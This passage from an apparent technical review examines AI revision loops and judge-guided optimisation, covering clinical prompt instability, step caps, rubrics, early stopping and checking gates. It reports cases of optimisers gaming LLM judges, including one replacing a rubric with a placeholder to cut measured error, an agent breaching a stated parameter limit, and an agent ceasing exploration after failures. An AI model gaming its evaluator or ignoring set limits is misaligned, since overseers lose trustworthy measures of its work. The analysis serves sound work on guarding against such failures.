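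The contrast between 81% and 33% exaggerates the benefit of the check. Every question in the unchecked loop could get a fifth rewrite. In the checked loop, a question got one only if the judge had approved all its earlier rewrites, so the comparison leaves out the questions where rewriting had stopped helping. The 72.5% figure is a better guide, although it comes from another AI judge, which may have shared some of the first judge's preferences. Cayir and colleagues' one objective measure was the accuracy of acronyms for given titles, which was 81.2% with their loop and 74.8% when the model answered once. Refinement helped, but this comparison does not isolate the check's contribution.

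The check was also least reliable at the point where it stopped the loop. When the researchers repeated the comparisons with the answers in random order, the judge always preferred the first rewrite to the original, but its consistency fell to 80% within four rewrites. It was close to 50% between the last accepted answer and the rejected one, so the decision to stop was almost random. This limits the damage near a peak, because a loop with about a 50% chance of stopping at each step will rarely continue for long. But an unreliable judge can also end a run that is still improving. A judge that recognises each real improvement 80% of the time has a 59% chance of stopping the loop before accepting four in a row.

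A loop that stops at the first failure can't recover from one. This rule would have stopped run E of the phone stand at the tie between revisions 1 and 2, assuming the judge treated a tie as no improvement. It would have avoided the collapse in revision 3 but missed the final stand, which was better than both. The clear-margin rule Kim tested has the same drawback if the loop ends at the first rejection.

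### Selecting afterwards or steering during the run

Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital compared two other remedies in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. They used a system that rewrites a prompt for finding symptoms in medical notes. Each version of the prompt classified 200 notes that clinicians had labelled. The system then explained the errors and rewrote the prompt to reduce either missed cases or false alarms. The researchers tested every version on another 200 notes.

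Over seven iterations the prompts got worse, a problem the researchers call optimisation instability. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Symptom | Share of notes with the symptom | F1 at iteration 1 | F1 at iteration 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
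| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

For brain fog, the share of cases the classifier found swung between 0 and 100%. A rewrite meant to reduce false alarms made it miss cases, the next rewrite overcorrected, and the swings grew as the direction kept reversing. This is step overshoot in text. Cagan and colleagues say the instability was worse for rarer symptoms. That fits the swings for brain fog, but the table doesn't show a steady pattern, since shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost much more than chest pain.

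Accuracy would not have shown this fall, so a loop guided by it would have had no signal to go back. At two iterations the brain fog classifier found no cases, yet its accuracy was at least 95% because almost all of the notes were negative.

The swings happened even though the system had a form of rollback. If F1 fell from one iteration to the next, the system went back to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid. This may have failed because the rule compared each prompt with the one just before it rather than with the best so far. Suppose F1 falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The system returns to the 0.6 prompt and writes a new one, which scores 0.4. Because 0.4 is higher than 0.3, the system continues from the new prompt instead of the 0.6 one.

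The first remedy was a guiding agent. When the results failed to improve, it told the system to abandon its current path and try another direction. The second was a selector, which let all seven iterations finish and then chose the prompt with the best F1 on the first set of notes. These are the F1 scores on the second set:

| Symptom | Guiding agent | Selector | Best available iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
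| Brain fog | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With the guiding agent, the brain fog prompt scored 0.47 on the notes used for development and 0 on the new ones. Cagan and colleagues conclude that active intervention gives a system more ways to overfit, and that selecting from the results afterwards is safer. In a plain-language account, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group advises more generally letting an unstable process run and then picking the best outcome. That account also says the guiding agent made the swings worse, but the paper reports that it reduced them on the development notes.

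The evidence is too limited to support such general advice. For all three symptoms, the selector chose iteration 1, so it prevented a collapse by discarding everything the loop did afterwards. For brain fog, that meant passing over a much better prompt from iteration 2. The brain fog results also depend on very few patients. A simple word list that flagged every note had an F1 of 0.058, which means only 6 of the 200 notes were positive. One more or one fewer correct detection would change the scores a lot. For shortness of breath, the two remedies did equally well.

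The phone-stand runs also suggest that steering can work. In run E, the final design was better than anything the agent had made before the collapse, so selecting from the first four versions would have given a worse stand. A loop can use both methods by saving the best version for delivery while the agent tries to improve on it.

### When an agent stops exploring

An agent can also become too cautious after a series of failures. In one of the database runs by Liu and colleagues, the agent stopped looking for improvements at iteration 22 of 50. It noted that every substantial change had made the store slower, broken it or run out of time, and decided that "the right move is to keep the champion configuration intact". It kept submitting iterations but no longer explored. A later run with a better prompt found a faster design, so the earlier run had not reached the limit.

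The researchers call this giving up from fear, though the agent's reasoning had some basis. Most changes near a peak do fail, and an agent that has seen only failures can't easily tell whether it has found the best design or only the best one within reach of its usual steps. In both cases, the logs contain a flat best score and a series of rejected attempts.

Rollback can contribute to this. If the agent always restarts from the same version and makes the same kinds of change, it collects more and more evidence that nothing works. The failures in this run were evidence only against particular changes to one design. In the failed phone-stand run, changing the optimisation method worked badly with one amount of material and well with another.

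Liu and colleagues dealt with the problem by encouraging the agent to keep exploring and telling it that failed attempts would not count against it. They don't report how often this worked. The instruction is reasonable when the software has saved the best version, because a failed attempt then uses up one iteration and leaves that version untouched. It would be risky in a loop that delivers whatever it produced last.

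## Design choices that limit overshoot

Developers can change how far an agent moves, what the judge rewards, when the loop stops and who checks the result. None of these measures deals fully with all three causes of a late decline. The entries below follow from how each measure works, not from a trial that compared them:

| Measure | Step overshoot | Proxy overshoot | Damage from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
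| Smaller or separate steps | Reduces it | Delays it | Reduces it if less text changes |
| A rubric that penalises excess | Little effect | Reduces it | Little effect |
| Limits enforced in code | Contains it | Contains it | Catches broken formats |
| Stopping early | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Checks outside the judge | Catch it | Catch it unless they share the judge's error | Catch it |

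### Smaller and separate steps

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that designs beams, trusses and frames, with limits on the size and target of each change. A finite-element program, which calculates stresses and deflections, first checks each design against building-code limits. The system then scores the design from 0 to 100 on safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the total is below 70, or safety or economy scores too low, the agent proposes three alternatives. Each may try to improve only the lowest-scoring of the four criteria, through changes of 10 to 30%.

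Across 44 design problems, the full loop raised the share of runs that met the code from 56.8% to 98.6%, but the step limits seem to have contributed little. When Luo and colleagues removed the adjustment rules on nine of the problems, the average score fell from 72.4 to 72.0. The loop analyses all three alternatives and takes the best, so it may already discard most steps that are too large.

Small steps can also leave a design stuck. Some frames started with a poor arrangement of members, which resizing could not fix. Frames averaged only 64.8 points and accounted for all of the runs that still violated the code, about six out of 440.

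Capping each cut at 30% would have slowed run B of the phone stand, but the volume fraction would still have kept falling. According to the published settings, the agent cut it by between 33% and 50% in every revision. With the cap, four revisions would have taken it from 0.15 to 0.105, 0.074, 0.051 and 0.036, which is between the two values that tied for the best score (0.05 and 0.03). After ten revisions, it would have reached 0.004. A cap gives the loop more chances to detect a peak, but the loop still needs some other mechanism to stop there.

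Specific criticism may make revisions smaller even without a cap on their size. In *Debate2Create* (2026), one agent changes the proportions of a simulated robot and another writes the reward that trains it to move. Four judges then comment on speed, stability, energy use and novelty. The average size of a parameter change was 0.126 with these judges and 0.220 without them. After one comment about marginal stability, for example, the design agent widened the robot's stance from 0.22 to 0.30 and thickened its torso from 0.14 to 0.16, and the score rose by 33%. But the sizes varied a lot in both conditions, and the comparison doesn't show that smaller changes produced better robots. The judges' comments take little compute compared with the simulations, which account for most of the roughly 40 GPU-hours per type of robot.

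Another option is to restrict which weakness the agent may work on. *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (Ravisankar, Abdolanezhad and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, that writes lists of job types for tradespeople to choose from. An editor model makes one change per round to the prompt that generates a list. Each change must address the lowest-scoring quality dimension that the editor has not targeted in the previous two rounds, so it can't keep strengthening the same one. The loop keeps a change only if the overall score improves.

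This rule would not have worked in the phone-stand loop, because its rubric had only one dimension, complexity. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which change affected the score, but it takes more rounds and can miss changes that help only in combination, such as using less material with a finer mesh.

### Testing an edit for what it breaks

An edit that fixes current failures can break cases that already worked. *STEVE* describes an example from prompt optimisation in which repeated edits based on failed questions raised accuracy to 88.9%, but after 12 steps the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. The failed questions were a poor proxy for the whole task, and the growing list of special instructions interfered with answering simple questions.

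*STEVE* therefore tests each new prompt on four questions that the current prompt gets wrong and on 20 that the original prompt got right. It accepts an edit only if

improvement on the failed questions − λ × loss on the preserved questions > 0

The weight λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step, so the test becomes stricter. Suppose an edit fixes two of the four failures, an improvement of 0.5, but breaks five of the 20 preserved questions, a loss of 0.25. At the first step, the result is 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the edit passes. At the twelfth step, λ is 2.6 and the result is 0.5 − 2.6 × 0.25 = −0.15, so the same edit fails.

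This addresses proxy overshoot and damage from rewriting, and it also rejects steps that are too large if the damage shows up in the preserved questions. The measured benefit was modest:

| Benchmark | With the test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Yes/no questions needing several facts | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Counting objects | 95.7% | 92.2% |

These gaps are much smaller than the collapse in the example. One reason may be that *STEVE* returns the prompt that did best on separate validation questions at the end of a run. If the runs without the test also did this, they could return an earlier prompt and avoid a late decline.

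The test adds about 72 model calls per step, because it tries three candidate prompts on 24 questions each. *STEVE* reports that a full run on the counting task cost about $4. Preserving more questions did not reliably improve accuracy on that task, which was 92.0% with five preserved questions, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. The final test had only 100 questions, so some of this variation is probably chance.

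### Rubrics that penalise excess

A rubric can reduce proxy overshoot by setting a target that the agent can miss by going too far. Luo and colleagues score economy partly by whether a structure uses a suitable share of its strength, so the score doesn't keep rising as the agent removes material. They also cap the total at 60 for any design that breaks the code. A total below 70 triggers further work, so such a design can't pass as finished.

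The loop's designs used about 5.8% less material than those made without feedback, and their average minimum safety factor fell from 10.4 to 6.7. This suggests the loop trimmed oversized structures while keeping almost all of them within the code. But the economy score barely changed, so the result is not clear evidence for that part of the rubric.

Ravisankar and colleagues penalise excess more directly. Their judge grades each job type separately, so a list full of near-duplicates could score well. They apply a deduction to the whole list to discourage the agent from adding near-duplicates, and another to penalise missing job types.

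The phone-stand rubric could work in a similar way. This rewrite is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it:

| Score | Original rubric, in brief | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extremely simple, very few branches | No branching, or a mass in which no branch is traceable |
| 3 | Moderate complexity, noticeable branching | Some branching, but too sparse or too crowded to resemble a tree |
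| 5 | Extremely complex, dense branching network | A clear trunk with two or three levels of branches, all traceable to the trunk |

The agent's instruction to "push further" could change as well. An equally untested replacement might be:

- If the score rose, continue in the same direction with a step no larger than the last one.
- If it stayed level or fell, return to the best version and try half the step, changing one setting.
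- If the best score is at least 4.5, stop and deliver that version.

The last rule would have ended run B at revision 2, given the scores it received. The new rubric would matter more in runs like the one where the judge scored the disordered final stand highest.

The drawback is that somebody has to say where the target is, and they may be wrong. But a slightly misplaced target can do less harm than no target. On the example curve, the user loses 0.4 points of quality with a judge whose score peaks at x = 6 instead of 5, and 2.5 points with the judge that adds two points per unit of boldness.

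### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

The agents in the phone-stand study had one explicit limit: "Do **NOT** go below 1.5 in density filter radius". Stewart and colleagues report that in one beam run the agent proposed 1.0 in the first revision and 0.5 in the second, without mentioning the rule. In the third revision it noticed the rule and proposed 1.5. The agent in phone-stand run E also cut the radius to 1.0, as one of six simultaneous changes.

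These breaches were substantial. The solver's filter gives less weight to elements further away, and on a regular mesh an element's nearest neighbours are one element width away. At a radius of 1.0 or less, those neighbours get zero weight, so the filter no longer sets a minimum thickness.

A line of code could have prevented this by rejecting any radius below 1.5. The same approach works for the volume fraction or the size of a change. It also limits proxy overshoot without correcting the judge. If the software rejects any x above 6, an agent that follows the score Q + 2x stops at x = 6, where quality is 9.6, instead of continuing to x = 7.5, where quality falls to 7.5. The limit has to be roughly right, though, and one that is too tight will block the best design.

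The software should also tell the agent when it changes a proposed setting. If it silently replaced 0.5 with 1.5, the history would link the result to 0.5, which the solver never used. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a related mistake, in which the instructions allowed up to four edits and three new examples per turn, but the code rejected anything over two edits or one example. This mismatch caused both of the recorded rejections for too many examples.

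### Stopping early

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, estimates the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect outputs from the model, each with a judge score and a true-quality score.
2. Replace each judge score with its rank, u, from 0 to 1.
3. For a given n, calculate how expected true quality would change if n rose slightly.
4. Find the n at which this change is zero, and round it to a whole number.

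Written as an integral over all ranks, the condition in the last step is

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The middle term is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it. At n = 3 this boundary is at about the 72nd percentile, so raising n makes outputs above it more likely and outputs below it less likely. The threshold is the value of n at which the resulting gains and losses in quality cancel. For the earlier example, Q(u) = u − u¹⁰, this happens when n² = 10, so n is about 3.16, which rounds to three samples.

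Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a judge altered to be wrong only about its top-scoring answers. Even when the errors were limited to the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. They then trained small reward models on the preferences of an established reward model, whose scores stood in for true quality, and applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found settings near the peak. When a small model disagreed with true reward throughout, the best setting ignored that model's scores.

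The method's main drawback is that it needs true-quality scores for calibration, though only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model could supply them, but the threshold would then be correct only as measured by that model. A developer should also check that quality rises before the chosen point and falls after it, because the change in quality is also zero at a minimum.

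These tests selected among outputs from a fixed model, so they don't show how many rounds a revision loop should run. To calibrate a loop in a similar way, a developer might run ten rounds on a sample of tasks, have people grade every version, and set the limit at the round with the highest average grade. One limit may not suit every task, since Kim's loops improved weak first versions but made strong ones worse.

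Existing loops mostly use simpler rules. Ravisankar and colleagues run five rounds and keep the best version. In all 132 occupations, that version appeared by round 3, and in five it was the original. Stopping after round 3 would therefore have given the same results with 40% fewer rounds, although this relies on the system's own scores and is clear only in hindsight. The team rejected a rule based on statistical convergence because the repeated evaluations would take more work than the rounds it saved.

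Luo and colleagues stop repairs as soon as a design meets the code, with a limit of ten rounds. If the loop reaches the limit, it marks the design as failed and leaves the decision to an engineer. This works well when software can check whether a design meets a definition of "good enough". Cayir and colleagues tested a rule that needs no such definition. It stops at the first rejected revision, but it depends on the judge when the judge is least reliable.

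Any early stop can lose a late improvement. A limit of nine rounds would have cost Rajasekaran the 3D gallery.

### Checks that outrank the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* presents PROCTOR, a system that Wahi designed so that a judge's approval is never enough to change a prompt. One model diagnoses failures and another drafts a patch. A third, the Teacher, grades the patch. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or apply changes. Each patch has to pass three gates:

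1. Fixed checks count the edits and examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still asks for the required output format. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection.
2. The Teacher assesses whether the patch is clear, workable and general enough.
3. The system applies the patch and reruns the training cases. It keeps the patch only if the pass rate has not fallen.

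An early prototype shows why the format check matters. An optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained scores, and the software filled in a 3 every time. Because the reference scores happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the placeholder.

Over about 50 iterations, the gates recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were of patches that lowered the pass rate after the Teacher had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher reads the text of a patch, which doesn't show how the patched prompt will perform. The total slightly overstates what the gates caught, because it includes the placeholder rubric, which the paper says only a human audit caught.

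PROCTOR's third gate relies on another LLM judge to decide whether free-form answers pass, so a patch that exploits that judge could get through. In one case, a judge failed an agent that had flagged an illegal 36-month contract term because the agent had not also flagged a stray semicolon. Wahi lists this fault as unsolved. The drafting model also gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections between them, so its last patch may suit the Teacher better without being a better patch.

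Held-out cases, which the models are never given, can reveal some of these problems. In PROCTOR's largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. The held-out rise amounts to only two more passing cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence of a general improvement. PROCTOR holds out no cases from sets of fewer than 20.

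It also plants "canary" cases, whose reference answers are so wrong that no honest analysis would produce them. A perfect score then suggests that the agent has seen the answers. This requires only one extra case per test set, but it can't detect an agent that has merely learned which words raise the judge's score.

Testing uses most of the compute. In one run on 100 cases, the tests used about 45 million tokens and the three models about 15,000. The fixed checks use almost no compute, so it makes sense to run them first.

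*Debate2Create* gives its judges even less authority, letting them only comment. The robot that gets farthest from its starting point in simulation wins. A mistaken judge can waste attempts but can't make a robot win over one that travels farther. Few tasks have a measure like this, though, and distance is a proxy if the user also cares about something else, such as energy use.

### Second judges, fresh judges and people

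A second judge doesn't help if it makes the same mistake. If both judges score a design as Q + 2x, their average still peaks at x = 7.5, and requiring both to approve each move changes nothing because they approve the same moves. If the second judge instead scores it as Q + x, the average peaks at about x = 6.9. Requiring both to approve each move would stop the agent near x = 6.25, where the second judge's score peaks.

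More judges do reduce independent noise. A developer may then trust the steadier scores more, although the shared error is as large as before.

Judges from different model families are less likely to make the same errors, but the panel in Zhou's experiment still accepted more wrong answers after training. Ravisankar and colleagues add seven critics from a different family to their main judge. By its own scores, the judge would have approved 125 of the 132 lists, while the judge and critics together approved 47 and sent the rest to people. This doesn't show that the 78 lists only the judge would have approved were worse, because the critics' penalties can only lower a score. In an earlier version, one critic could veto any change, and the loop stalled on some occupations.

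A fresh judge, like the offline one in the essay experiment, is given the task and rubric but not the conversation. It requires one extra call per version and removes errors that come from the shared history, but not those built into the model or the rubric. The agent shouldn't have access to the fresh judge's scores, since they would then become another target.

Human review remains the most direct check on subjective work. At Thumbtack, people approve every list before it goes live, and their comments feed into the next run. To spot-check for overshoot, people could compare the last version with an earlier one without knowing which is which. Small samples will reliably catch only strong effects. Suppose people prefer the earlier version 70% of the time, and the developer acts only if at least 15 of 20 comparisons favour it, a result that would occur about 2% of the time if people had no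 preference. The check would detect the decline in about 42% of cases. With 50 comparisons and a threshold of 33, that would rise to about 78%.
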